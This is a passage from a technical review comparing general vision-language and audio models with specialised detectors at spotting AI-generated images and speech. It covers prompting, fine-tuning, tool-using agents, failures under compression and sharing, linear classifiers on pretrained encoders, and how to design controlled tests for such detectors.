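The phrase about artifacts also did best in five of six comparisons on two other collections. The best position for it varied by model. On a smaller GenImage sample, Qwen scored 64.8% when its answer began with the phrase and 50.2% when the user's question contained a similar instruction, while Llama did better with the instruction in the question. The effect of small changes in wording could also vary by collection. "Let's examine the flaws" raised Qwen's score on one collection from 46.7% to 58.3% but lowered it on pictures of faces from 42.3% to 40.0%.

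Kachwala and colleagues also cut the answers off at several points and forced a verdict. When Qwen answered freely, it was more than 85% confident from the start, and further writing barely improved its accuracy. When the researchers supplied the opening words, its confidence fell at first, and its accuracy then rose as it wrote. The opening apparently kept the model from settling on "real" too early.

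The phrase contains no information about the picture, so any evidence behind the improvement must already have been available to the language model. But a higher macro F1 doesn't prove that the model got better at telling fakes from photographs. Suppose a model catches 10% of fakes and flags 2% of photographs. Its sensitivity (d′) is 0.77, and its macro F1 on a balanced set is 43%. If a phrase about artifacts only makes the model more likely to answer "fake", it might catch 65% of fakes and flag 35% of photographs. Its d′ would stay the same, but its macro F1 would rise to 65%, a gain about as large as Qwen's. The phrase may therefore have corrected a bias toward "real" rather than improved the model's perception.

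The evidence may also have been visible. In one example, Qwen correctly flagged a generated strawberry after the phrase, citing its smooth texture and even lighting, both of which a person could notice.

### Training the encoder before the reasoning

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seeing Before Reasoning* that developers train models to explain fakes before the models can perceive them. They train their own system, Forensic-Chat, on perception first and explanation second. In the first step, they freeze the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and train only the encoder, on 25,000 photographs and copies of them made with Stable Diffusion 2.1's compressor and decompressor. The model has to answer in one word, such as "real" or "fake". In the second step, they freeze the encoder and train the language part on dialogues about 34,000 other pictures, half of them generated. The dialogues compare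 what a picture shows with common sense.

The two training steps were tested separately and together on seven sets of pictures. Average accuracy was 22.9% before training, 90.3% after the first step alone, 93.3% after the second alone and 98.3% after both. The starting figure is low because four of the sets contain only fakes, and the model classified nearly all of them as real before training. Those four sets also can't show how often the model mistakes real photographs for fakes. On the three sets that include photographs, the first step alone raised accuracy from about 50% to between 83% and 96%.

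The first step used no generated pictures, yet the model then scored 95.8% on BigGAN, an older generator with a very different design. Its training on decompressed copies therefore carried over to at least some other generators, whereas pixel training transferred poorly for the Qwen model in *AlignGemini*.

Picture size may be part of the explanation. Forensic-Chat was trained on pictures that were all scaled to about a million pixels. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy was very poor on small pictures but improved greatly when they enlarged the same files. Enlarging adds no information, but each token in this model covers 28 by 28 pixels, so an enlarged picture gets more tokens for the same detail. Small pictures were also unlike the training pictures, which could explain some of the difference.

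The new perception was fragile. On WildRF, a collection of pictures from Facebook, Reddit and Twitter, the model scored 61.6% after the first step alone, probably because compression had damaged the traces. Adding the second step raised the score to 81.1%.

### Reading out what the encoder already contains

In *DF-LLaVA*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) leave the encoder unchanged. They train a small classifier on the encoder's summary of each picture to estimate the probability that the picture is fake, then state that probability in a sentence in the prompt. Finally, they fine-tune the connector and language model of LLaVA-1.5 on these prompts, so that the model learns how far to rely on the classifier's estimate.

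The added sentence helped most when fine-tuning was light. With LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, the sentence raised accuracy on the FakeClue benchmark from 66.5% to 85.1%. When Shen and colleagues trained all the weights of the connector and language model, the sentence raised accuracy from 90.3% to 93.4%.

But the classifier alone scored 91.1%. On DMimage, which tests how well the system generalises, the classifier caught 90.7% of fakes and accepted 88.9% of photographs, a d′ of about 2.5. The full system caught 96.0% of fakes but accepted only 74.8% of photographs, a d′ of about 2.4. Adding the language model made the system label more images as fake but did not make it better at telling fakes from photographs, and the model's main contribution was the written explanation.

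### Adding the trace halfway through

Training the language model itself on pixel traces can severely hurt its performance on other visual tasks. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights in the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on photographs and their decompressed copies, its score on BLINK, a general test of visual perception, fell from 54.8% to 3.7%. They interpret this as a conflict between learning artifacts and keeping semantic knowledge. But BLINK's questions are multiple-choice, so random guessing would score far above 3.7%. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, perhaps by replying "real" or "fake" to everything, so the score doesn't measure how well it still understood pictures.

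Their alternative, Deep-VRM, uses two copies of the encoder. The original feeds the language model as usual. The second copy, which LoRA adapts to pixel traces, bypasses the first 15 layers and joins the picture's representation just before layer 16:

h′ = 0.5 h + 0.5 V(I)

Here h is the representation of the picture after 15 layers, and V(I) is the adapted encoder's output for picture I. After initial training on ordinary real and generated pictures, the first 15 layers stay frozen while the later ones learn to use the mixture. With this design, training on the copies left the BLINK score at 54.8%.

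Adding the trace at layer 4 instead of layer 16 lowered accuracy on WildRF from 89.5% to 74.8%. Layers 12 and 20 worked almost as well as layer 16, so the exact position seems unimportant as long as it isn't too early. But moving the entry point also changes how many layers stay frozen. When the trace entered at layer 16 but every layer was trained, accuracy was 83.5%, so some of the benefit probably comes from freezing the early layers.

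Lin and colleagues also trained other systems on the same pictures. Across four benchmarks, Qwen with ordinary LoRA averaged 72.0%, the specialised detector AIDE 85.3% and Deep-VRM 93.0%. A version that fed both encoders' outputs into the language model at the start reached 89.3%. Most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning seems to come from the second encoder, and a smaller part from adding its output midway through the language model. The second encoder requires an extra encoding pass for every picture.

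### Fine-tuning audio models

Fine-tuned audio models can be very accurate on recordings like those they were trained on. Gu and colleagues reached an equal error rate of 1.3% on ASVspoof 2019 by training only the language part of a Qwen model. Training the encoder as well lowered it to 0.41%, compared with 0.83% for the best specialised detector in their comparison. The error rate was still below 5% when they used only about 200 labelled clips for training.

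On In-the-Wild, however, the same fully trained model had an equal error rate of 27.0%, compared with 30.5% for the best specialised detector trained on the same data. The general model kept a small advantage, but it failed on unfamiliar recordings much as the specialists did.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DFALLM*, attribute audio language models' poor detection of deepfake audio to Whisper, the speech-recognition encoder most of them use. They replaced it with Wav2Vec2-BERT, which learned by predicting masked stretches of sound, and trained the resulting model on ten collections of recordings. Its accuracy averaged 94.1% on two sets of unfamiliar recordings, including In-the-Wild, compared with 79.7% for the same language model with a small Whisper encoder. Wav2Vec2-BERT with a simple classifier and no language model scored 92.8%, so the language model added little accuracy. Using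 a language model 14 times as large lowered accuracy slightly.

A speech-recognition encoder can work well, though, if the rest of the system uses it differently. *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) combined the output of all 25 layers of such an encoder, with small adapters. This fits the earlier probes of Audio Flamingo 3, in which the early and middle layers held more acoustic detail than the last. Changing how the system used the encoder cut the equal error rate on ASVspoof 5, a newer collection, from 9.6% to 3.1%, while swapping the language model changed it by only 0.5 points.

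VeriSpoof-Base was trained on about 380,000 clips from eight collections, which took about 14 hours on one graphics processor. Its equal error rate on In-the-Wild was 1.2%, far below the 27.0% that Gu and colleagues obtained, but the encoder, design and training data all differ, so the improvement has no single clear cause. Across 16 test sets, VeriSpoof-Base averaged 96% balanced accuracy, while six general audio models without such training averaged between 52% and 65%.

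A larger version, VeriSpoof-Plus, added about four million training clips. With a single threshold across 14 public test sets, its error rate was 2.1%, compared with 4.4% for VeriSpoof-Base and 9.5% for the best open detector from another team. The gains were largest where the new training clips came from the same collection as the test set. On Codecfake, for example, the error rate fell from 5.0% to 0.1%. However, it rose from 1.2% to 1.9% on In-the-Wild.

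### Calling a forensic tool

A general model can also leave the perception to other programs and judge which of their results to rely on. In *Dissecting Agentic Forensics*, Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026) gave general models the results of seven detectors, each built for particular manipulations, such as altered faces or repainted regions. One model first discards irrelevant results, such as a face detector's score when the picture shows no face. A judge then gives a verdict based on the picture and the remaining results.

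The table shows results on 100 manipulated and 100 authentic pictures from sources that none of the detectors had been trained or evaluated on.

| How the system decides | Manipulated pictures caught | Authentic pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector over its threshold | 100% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 95% | 47% |
| GPT-5 as judge, Gemma 4 checking relevance | 86% | 82% |

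The rule in the first row is easy to beat. If seven detectors each independently flagged 32% of authentic pictures, 93% of those pictures would trigger at least one detector. Higher thresholds might have removed many of these false alarms without any language model, but Li and colleagues kept every threshold at 0.5.

The system with GPT-5 as judge reduced the false alarms from 93 to 18. It also accepted as authentic 14 manipulated pictures that at least one detector had flagged, so general models do dismiss alarms about manipulated pictures. A detector unsuited to the manipulation can flag the right picture by accident, and the totals don't show how many of those alarms came from a suitable one. The system caught 86 manipulated pictures and credited a suitable detector for 72 of them. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.6 with Gemma 4, 1.7 with GPT-4o and 2.0 with GPT-5, so the stronger judge was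 better at telling manipulated pictures from authentic ones and didn't only shift the threshold.

Records of each detector's past performance could help a judge make better decisions. *AgentFoX* (2026) gives such records to a language model, which uses them to settle disagreements between detectors.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FACT*, instead train a model to choose its tools. The toolbox has five detectors and eight simpler measurements of properties such as noise, frequencies and compression. GPT-5.1 first tries the tools on labelled pictures and drafts changes to its written instructions, and the system keeps a change only if it improves accuracy on other pictures. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then learns to imitate records of GPT-5.1 using the tools. In a final round of training, it earns a reward

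R = R_task − 0.01 C − penalties

R_task is 1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "uncertain". C is the total cost of the tools the model used, and the penalties discourage malformed answers and invalid tool calls. The cost term reduced average tool cost by 11% and accuracy by only 0.1 points.

Chen and colleagues tested the systems on 900 pictures, half of them from nine recent generators that the agent's training had left out.

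| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.1 with tools and learned instructions | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of the five detectors | 75.3% |
| Best single detector | 76.9% |
| Trained agent | 82.4% |

Tools helped GPT-5.1 a lot, but it did no better than a simple vote. Only the agent with specific training beat the best detector, and nobody could have been sure before the test which detector that would be. The photographs came from the same four collections as those in another of the researchers' tests. If the training also used these collections, the agent could have learned what their photographs look like, and only the fakes would have been new to it.

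Comparisons with a single detector can make an agent look better than it is. In *Perception, Verdict, and Evolution* (2026), the agent ForeAgent scored 82.2% on highly realistic fakes and real pictures, while the detector AIDE scored 65.8%. But GPT-5 came close to ForeAgent on both classes, so the large lead over AIDE is weak evidence that the agent's design explains its higher score.

### A specialist with a language interface

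For detection, a general model trained on labelled examples is a specialised detector that can also answer in words. It sometimes loses much of its general ability. When Lin and colleagues asked the fine-tuned detector FakeVLM only to describe a picture, it still answered whether the picture was fake. Forensic-Chat, however, kept most of its general ability, with its BLINK score falling from 54.8% before training to 51.4% after.

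Such a model can also share a specialist's blind spots. Forensic-Chat caught 99.1% of fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose pictures were in its training data, but only 22.8% from Stable Diffusion XL and 32.6% from Adobe Firefly. It caught 37.0% from Stable Diffusion 2, even though the copies it trained on were made with version 2.1's decompressor. Deep-VRM caught 95.8%, 86.5% and 71.9% from the last three generators, respectively, so these particular gaps are not inevitable.

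Detectors can also mistake unfamiliar genuine material for fake. Using a single threshold chosen for all its test sets together, VeriSpoof-Plus flagged 92.9% of genuine Russian audiobook recordings as fake. With a threshold suited to that material, it could still separate real from fake Russian speech with an error rate below 2%. Xiao and Dang recommend choosing the threshold using genuine speech from each new language or setting, which requires the operator to notice that the material has changed.

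A fair test of whether a remedy has improved a general model's perception would therefore use traces absent from the model's training and compare the model with a small classifier trained on the same data. DF-LLaVA and DFALLM barely beat such classifiers at separating real from fake. The language model was more useful for related questions. The segments DFALLM marked as fake overlapped the true ones by 74%, compared with 54% for its encoder alone. On recordings with only a short synthetic passage, VeriSpoof-Base caught 78.4% of fakes when it answered directly and 99.6% when it first wrote down where the synthetic speech was.

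An agent with tools is easier to keep up to date than a retrained model, because a developer can add a detector for a new kind of fake without training the general model again. But if none of the tools can detect a particular trace, the agent can rely only on the general model's perception.

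## When do specialised detectors fail?

Training adjusts a detector until it separates the real and fake examples in its training set, using any difference that works. Suppose every fake in the set comes from one generator, whose method of enlarging pictures leaves a faint checkerboard pattern. A detector that measures the checkerboard makes no mistakes in training, so it doesn't have to learn a second clue. It then labels fakes from a generator that enlarges pictures differently as real, because they have no checkerboard.

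*Simplicity Prevails* reports results for CNNSpot, a detector design from 2020, after training on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its balanced accuracy was 99.8% on new pictures from that generator and 99.6% on pictures from version 1.5, but only 53.0% on BigGAN and 50.1% on VQDM, two generators that work differently. On Chameleon, the collection of hard-to-spot fakes, it correctly labelled 97.9% of the photographs as real but caught only 12.8% of the fakes.

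Ordinary processing can remove the trace even when the generator is familiar. Resizing averages fine detail away, and JPEG compression, which many websites use, rounds it away. JPEG describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the strength c of each pattern as a multiple of a step q:

c′ = q × round(c/q)

The steps are usually larger for fine patterns, which people hardly notice. If q is 20, a trace that raises a pattern's strength from 3 to 7 disappears because both values round to 0, but one that raises it from 8 to 12 survives because the stored value changes from 0 to 20. Light compression may therefore only weaken a trace spread over many blocks, but repeated uploads can remove more of it.

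### New voices and new recordings

*AUDETER* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how an unfamiliar generator affects fake-speech detectors. The team produced about three million fake clips with 11 text-to-speech systems and 10 vocoders, which turn sound features into audio. Each fake matches a real recording from one of four collections.

In one experiment, each detector was trained on crowdsourced real speech and fakes from a single system. A detector trained on fakes from the vocoder HiFi-GAN had an equal error rate of 0.1% on new HiFi-GAN clips, but 49.1%, about chance, on clips from another vocoder, BigVGAN.

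Unfamiliar real speech caused almost as much trouble. A detector trained on Fish-Speech fakes had an error rate of 0.1% on new Fish-Speech clips, but 37.2% when the real recordings and scripts came from the US Congress. Some error rates on the congressional material exceeded 95%, which means the detectors consistently rated fakes as more genuine than real speech. The detectors may have partly learned what crowdsourced recordings sound like and rejected real speech that sounded different.

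Wang and colleagues also tested nine established detectors without retraining them. One of the best, XLR-SLS, has an equal error rate of 7.5% on In-the-Wild. AUDETER pairs real recordings from the same collection with new fakes, so the comparison mostly isolates the change of generator. On the text-to-speech fakes, the detector's error rate averaged 35.8%, ranging from 10.1% for YourTTS, released in 2022, to 67.2% for F5-TTS, which the researchers date to 2025. Newer systems were harder to detect on average, but the error rate was 47.5% for VITS, from 2021, and 15.0% for Fish-Speech, from 2024.

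Retraining XLR-SLS on two of the four collections cut its error rate on In-the-Wild to 1.9%, although this is the best result rather than an average over training runs. On another collection, DFADD, the same retraining raised the error rate from 7.5% to 22.8%. Wang and colleagues blame synthesis systems with very distinctive traces, which can dominate what a detector learns. They trained a related detector in two stages and left two such systems out of the first stage. Its error rate on DFADD was 6.3%, compared with 27.7% when it learned from all the systems at once.

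### Shared, printed and photographed pictures

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, measured what happens to pictures after they are generated. Their collection, RRDataset, has 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures. They sent each one two to six times through services such as WhatsApp, Facebook and Telegram. They also "re-digitised" the pictures by scanning prints or photographing prints, screens and projections.

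The study compared 17 detectors with ten general models. It fine-tuned nearly all the detectors on part of RRDataset but gave the general models only an instruction. The table shows the share of fakes that six of these systems caught. The last column gives their accuracy on real and generated pictures across all three conditions.

| Judge | Original | After sharing | Re-digitised | Overall accuracy |
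|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 98.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 64.6% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% | 79.4% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| DRCT | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 79.4% | 69.2% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.1% | 71.3% | 62.3% | 82.5% |

After sharing, SAFE labelled about 1% of the fakes and about 1% of the photographs as fake. Its d′ fell from 3.3 to roughly zero, so a different threshold would not have helped. DIRE, which checks how well an image generator can reconstruct a picture, still worked on shared pictures but failed on those recaptured with a camera or scanner. People also did worse on shared pictures. Those who judged everyday scenes caught 65% of the original fakes and 47% of the shared ones.

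GPT-4o was more accurate overall than 16 of the 17 detectors, without any training on the collection. But seven of the ten general models scored below 70%. The content of the pictures may also have helped, because many of the real ones came from news agencies and a language model wrote the prompts for many of the fakes.

Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, tried to remove such differences. A model described each real picture, a second model turned the description into a prompt, and several of 42 generators produced a matching fake. For the hardest part of the collection, the researchers estimated how common real and generated pictures were among those with similar content, quality and structure, and kept a picture only if

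|log(p_real / p_generated)| ≤ 0.5

At this limit, one class is about 1.65 times as common as the other. If the estimates are right and the classes are equally frequent overall, a judge using only those features could be right at most 62% of the time on such a picture.

The pictures in REALIS went through random chains of processing, such as blur, noise and repeated compression, and were usually shrunk too. The best existing detector had an AUROC of 0.550. The best prompted general model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.622, and the best detector retrained on REALIS reached 0.752. The detector RINE scored 0.973 on the older GenImage benchmark but 0.443 on REALIS. The chains are harsher than a typical repost, so these scores are better evidence of weaknesses than of everyday accuracy. Deliberate tampering also lowers detectors' accuracy.

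Training detectors on many generators seems to solve much of the problem with unfamiliar ones. The retrained detectors were trained on 19 generators, and on the ordinary test set they averaged 0.865 on generators from that group and 0.853 on others. Some newer generators remained difficult even when the images were unprocessed, and the average for Kandinsky 5 was only 0.64. Kandinsky 5 shares its compressor and decompressor with FLUX, whose images were easier to detect, so a familiar decompressor doesn't guarantee detection.

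Some detectors also had unsuitable thresholds. The detector DMID had an AUROC of about 0.92 on pictures from one version of FLUX, but caught only 35% of the fakes at its default threshold. The retrained detectors caught an average of 72% of fakes in the validation pictures but only 45% in the hardest part, while their false alarm rate stayed at about 16%.

### A general encoder with a small classifier

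The best retrained detector on the processed REALIS pictures was UFD, which in its original design is only a linear classifier on the general-purpose encoder CLIP. *Simplicity Prevails* tests this kind of detector with newer encoders. If x is the list of numbers that the encoder produces for a picture, the classifier calculates

s = w · x + b

and calls the picture fake if s is above a threshold. Training sets only the weights w and the constant b, while the encoder stays frozen. All the linear classifiers learned from photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures in GenImage, as did most of the specialised detectors. DDA, which learned from decompressed copies of photographs, kept its own training.

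The table shows balanced accuracy. "Internet" averages four collections from social media and forums, and AIGI-Holmes covers ten recent generators. The last two columns average the nine generators of AIGI-Now, whose absurd scenes have almost no pixel traces left.

| Detector | GenImage | Internet | AIGI-Holmes | AIGI-Now, pixel traces | AIGI-Now, absurd scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear on DINOv3 | 96.4% | 94.0% | 97.2% | 84.0% | 88.8% |
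| Linear on PE | 93.8% | 89.9% | 97.8% | 90.6% | 87.6% |
| Linear on MetaCLIP 2 | 89.2% | 84.2% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 86.9% |
| DDA | 89.0% | 85.0% | 96.3% | 83.4% | 56.8% |
| AIDE | 76.8% | 56.5% | 97.0% | 77.2% | 57.2% |

The specialised detectors kept up with the linear classifiers on AIGI-Holmes, so new generators alone did not make them fail. The linear classifiers' advantage was largest on internet pictures and absurd scenes, where processing had damaged the pixel traces. These classifiers were trained only on ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures, so they probably detected a general look of generated images rather than the absurdity itself.

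The linear classifiers' detection rates also fell less after images were shared. On RRDataset, the one built on DINOv3 detected 93.0% of original fakes, 71.2% after sharing and 64.7% after re-digitising, while DDA detected 89.5%, 53.2% and 29.8% respectively.

A follow-up from August 2026, *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, compares more designs. The table gives balanced accuracy on nine sets of internet pictures and on four standard benchmarks. In the "text start" rows, the classifier's initial weights are the encoder's representations of two phrases instead of random values.

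| Detector | Type | Internet | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Older specialised design | 56.5% | 61.0% |
| AIDE | Older specialised design | 57.0% | 75.8% |
| DDA | Older specialised design | 86.3% | 81.9% |
| MIRROR | Specialised design, modern encoder | 93.4% | not reported |
| FGTS | Specialised design, modern encoder | 95.5% | 90.4% |
| ARA | Specialised design, modern encoder | 97.2% | not reported |
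| DINOv3 | Linear | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| PE | Linear | 84.8% | 95.2% |
| PE | Linear, text start | 92.9% | 96.5% |
| MoEViE | Linear | 81.4% | 93.5% |
| MoEViE | Linear, text start | 98.5% | 95.5% |

The text start works because PE and MoEViE represent pictures and phrases in the same space. The classifier's initial weights are in effect

w = t("AI generated") − t("a real photo")

where t gives the representation of a phrase. Even without any training on labelled pictures, these weights scored 86.5% on the internet pictures with PE and 91.6% with MoEViE. Swapping the two phrases before training lowered PE's final score from 92.9% to 38.7%, so the meaning of the words clearly mattered.

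These results make the distinction between generalists and specialists less clear. Broad pretraining produces the visual features needed for detection, and a small classifier learns from labelled pictures how to use them. Text can help set up the classifier, but no language model has to write an answer. This is consistent with the earlier results from DF-LLaVA and DFALLM, where adding a language model to a trained classifier barely improved detection.

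Specialised design still has some value. ARA builds on DINOv3 and beats the plain linear classifier on the same encoder by 2.9 points. The older detectors' poor scores may therefore be due more to their encoders and training data than to specialisation.

### Have the encoders already seen generated images?

*Simplicity Prevails* attributes the newer encoders' success to generated pictures in their web training data, some of them captioned with their source. The number of URLs from two AI-art sites in a large public web archive grew rapidly from 2023. Given a list of phrases, PE and MetaCLIP 2 matched Chameleon's fakes most closely with "AI generated", while the original 2021 CLIP matched them with "modern design". For 3,000 pictures collected from a Midjourney forum in late 2025, both newer encoders ranked "midjourney_images" first.

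The researchers also compared two versions of DINOv3, one trained on web images and the other on satellite images. A classifier built on the web version caught 89.5% of Chameleon's fakes, while one built on the satellite version caught 12.1%. They take this as proof that exposure to generated pictures explains the gap, but the satellite version had not learned from ordinary photographs of faces or streets either, which could also explain it. Training the same encoder on web images with and without the generated ones would settle the question, but they consider this too expensive.

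One result in the follow-up suggests that exposure is not the whole explanation. A classifier built on OpenCLIP, whose training datasets date from 2022, scored 86.3% on AIGI-Now, which uses much newer generators. This was slightly above the 85.6% for DINOv3. On internet pictures, however, OpenCLIP scored only 61.3%. An encoder can apparently tell real images from fakes in fairly clean test sets without having seen similar fakes, but exposure may matter more for the varied pictures people post online.

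If exposure does matter, a frozen encoder will gradually become less effective on new generators. Retraining the small classifier may not be enough when a generator's pictures look unlike anything in the encoder's training data, and a new encoder can learn from those pictures only after they have spread. Accuracy would then be lowest in the first months after a generator's release. FOX, which also uses DINOv3, already showed widely varying success across recent generators.

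### What the linear classifiers miss

A linear classifier usually works from one summary of the whole picture, so a small repainted patch has little influence on the result. On partly edited pictures, the classifier on DINOv3 caught 45% to 61% of the fakes. A specialised detector called Effort caught 77% to 80%, but it also labelled 61% of Chameleon's real photographs as fake. It may therefore catch more fakes largely because it labels more pictures as fake, whether or not they are.

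Fine-tuning the encoder can make it less accurate. *Simplicity Prevails* reports that when PE was fine-tuned with LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, its accuracy on Chameleon fell from 95.9% to 71.9% with a small adapter and to 63.5% with a larger one. The encoder had probably become too specialised in the traces of one generator, a weakness that also limits purpose-built detectors.

The linear classifiers also usually missed the trace that a decompressor leaves in a photograph. The one on DINOv3 flagged 7.9% of photographs copied through Stable Diffusion 2's compressor and decompressor, and 0.4% of copies made with version 3.5. DDA flagged 99.7% and 68.2% respectively. The test doesn't establish the claim in *Simplicity Prevails* that the encoders are "essentially blind" to this trace, because the classifiers had never trained on such copies. Probes that did train on them could often detect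 the trace inside a Qwen model. The test does show that a detector can recognise most generated pictures without using the decompressor's trace. A detector trained specifically to find that trace is therefore a better choice for checking whether a file has passed through a generator's decompressor.

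## When is a general model enough, and how can one test it?

General models now match or beat specialised ones at many visual tasks. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six of the strongest general systems available in September 2026 on 34 abilities, from reading documents to guiding a robot. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six on 32 abilities. The table compares some of its results with those of specialised models, and higher is better in every row.

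| Task | Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in a picture | F1 | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Outlining objects | Overlap | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Judging image quality | Accuracy | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | F1 | 23.8 | 57.1 |
| Locating objects in satellite images | Overlap | 26.4 | 75.5 |
| Restoring damaged pictures | Decibels | 17.7 | 30.7 |

On the pathology images, where people score 82.0, models could often find a cell nucleus but not name its type. The restoration scores compare each restored picture with the undamaged original:

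PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared error of the pixels, so a gap of 13 decibels means a squared error about 20 times as large. The two scores correspond to typical errors of roughly 33 and 7 grey levels out of 255. In a dark photograph of a bowling alley, GPT-6 Astra's version showed five pins instead of four. GPT-6 Astra directed a separate image generator, so the score partly reflects that generator.

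Rasheed and colleagues link the remaining gaps to tasks that need precise geometry, consistency across video frames, faithful reconstruction or specialised knowledge of fine detail. They did not test the detection of generated images. The closest task to artifact detection that they tested was judging image quality, but that mostly concerns flaws people can see and name, such as blur and noise. Detecting a decompressor's trace is probably one of the hard tasks, because the trace lies in exact pixel values.

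One general model's success at a task is weak evidence that another will succeed. On finding objects, Qwen 3.8-Max scored 87.0 and Claude Fable 5 scored 31.1. Some of the reference scores come from older general models, so a model that beats them has not necessarily beaten a specialist.

Extra effort helped on some tasks. Tools added only 4% to 20% to GPT-6 Astra's running cost, while more reasoning raised it up to 13-fold, sometimes for a small improvement. Reasoning helped most where the model already had part of the ability, for example when it recognised an object but had to work out its 3D position.

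### Easy for people, hard for models

Two recent benchmarks show how uneven these abilities are. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes ActiveVision, a set of 85 items that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as following one rope through a tangle or comparing outlines in two panels. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 had done very well on generated portraits but scored 3.5% on ActiveVision.

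Raising GPT-5.5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased its accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, at almost a hundred times the cost. When the models looked for differences between panels, they missed 73% to 100% of the real differences but reported false ones at most 21% of the time. A test that counted only false alarms would therefore make such a monitor seem reliable.

Agents that could write and run their own image-processing code did better, scoring up to 50.6%. They took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63 per item, while a person needed about half a minute. They also often failed to notice when their code had misread the picture, for instance by treating a shadowed hedge as a path through a maze, which made the code less useful to them.

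Those tests date from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. In November, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 2,876 questions that three annotators had all answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored 84% on tracing lines, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28%, but only 27.5% on counting. Its overall score was 65.6%. A question counts as solved if any of three attempts is right, which raises the score, but Su and colleagues had also removed questions that models found easy, which lowers it.

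In one example, GPT-6 Astra favored a meaningful word over the letters shown. A speech bubble contained the misspelled word "cirto", and the model read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", three times. The letters were clearly visible, so this is a much coarser failure than missing a pixel trace.

### Fakes that people actually share

General models can be the better choice for judging whether a picture shows a real event. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, collected 600 generated or edited pictures that had circulated online, many of them from fact-checking sites, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. Eight general models averaged 73% balanced accuracy, compared with 58% for ten specialised detectors. Six detectors built on fine-tuned general models averaged 60%.

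Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, catching 60.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the real photographs. The best specialised detector, B-Free, caught 36.3% and wrongly flagged 3.1%. Knowledge of the world explains part of the difference. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the 2025 wildfires.

Such knowledge has limits. Fact-checkers had already exposed many of these pictures, so the models may have learned about some of them in training. Knowing about the Hollywood sign also doesn't help someone tell whether an ordinary photograph of a kitchen has passed through a generator's decompressor.

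### Testing a proposed monitor

A general benchmark can't show whether a monitor will find a particular trace, so anyone who plans to use the monitor has to test it on that trace. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model can recognise photographs that have been through a decompressor has to test it on such photographs.

A good test starts with pairs that differ only in the target signal. For example, each pair could be a photograph and its decompressed copy, at the same size and in the same file format, with the model judging each file separately. Suppose the model gives both files the same answer in 170 of 200 pairs. In the other 30, it flags only the copy 24 times and only the original 6 times. A judge that could not perceive the trace of compression would split those 30 about evenly, and would get 24 or more right in only about one test in 1,400, so the model evidently registers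 the trace. But it flags copies only 9 percentage points more often than originals, which is far too little for a useful monitor.

Real edits allow the same kind of test. Yu and colleagues used 20 edited pictures and their originals. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system, classified both pictures correctly in only 8 pairs. B-Free did so in 4, but it scored the edited picture higher than the original in 13, so some of its errors come from an unsuitable threshold. With only 20 pairs, small differences between systems could be due to chance.

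Testers also need controls in which the target signal is absent but everything else stays the same. If the monitor does just as well on these, it was relying on something other than that signal. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, reported an AUROC of 0.996 for their best single detector on 2,000 real and generated faces, then found that the two classes had different JPEG settings. In the 500 files they checked, a program could have separated real from fake by reading only the file header.

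The right control depends on what else might reveal the answer. Yu and colleagues cropped social media posts down to the picture. The general models' catch rate fell by 45 points on 12 posts where this removed both a sign of AI generation and text about the claimed event, but hardly changed on 35 posts where it removed neither. Zhang and colleagues left out the picture, and GPT-5.5 still answered 2 of the 85 questions correctly, as many as it had with the picture at its lowest reasoning setting. Recordings in which the voice contradicts the words serve the same purpose for audio.

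A monitor that finds a strong trace may miss a weak one. If x is a photograph and x̂ is its decompressed copy, testers can blend them to give the trace any strength α:

x_α = x + α(x̂ − x)

At α = 0 this is the original, at 1 it is the copy, and at 2 the difference between them is doubled. Measuring d′ at each strength shows how strong a trace must be for the model to detect it. If d′ stays near zero even at 2, a better prompt is unlikely to help much. Rounding to whole pixel values erases very weak differences, which limits how low α can go. The test files should also undergo the same compression and resizing as files in actual use, just as forensic scientists validate a voice-comparison system under the conditions of the case.

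A poor result is easier to interpret beside a baseline that receives the same input, so if the model shrinks pictures, the baseline must use the shrunken versions. Testers can train a linear probe on an open model's activations. For a closed model, they can resize the pictures by its published rules and train a small detector on them.

| Baseline | Model's answers | Likely explanation | What to try |
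|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Near chance | The signal is gone, or the baseline is too weak | A better copy, or a tool that opens the original file |
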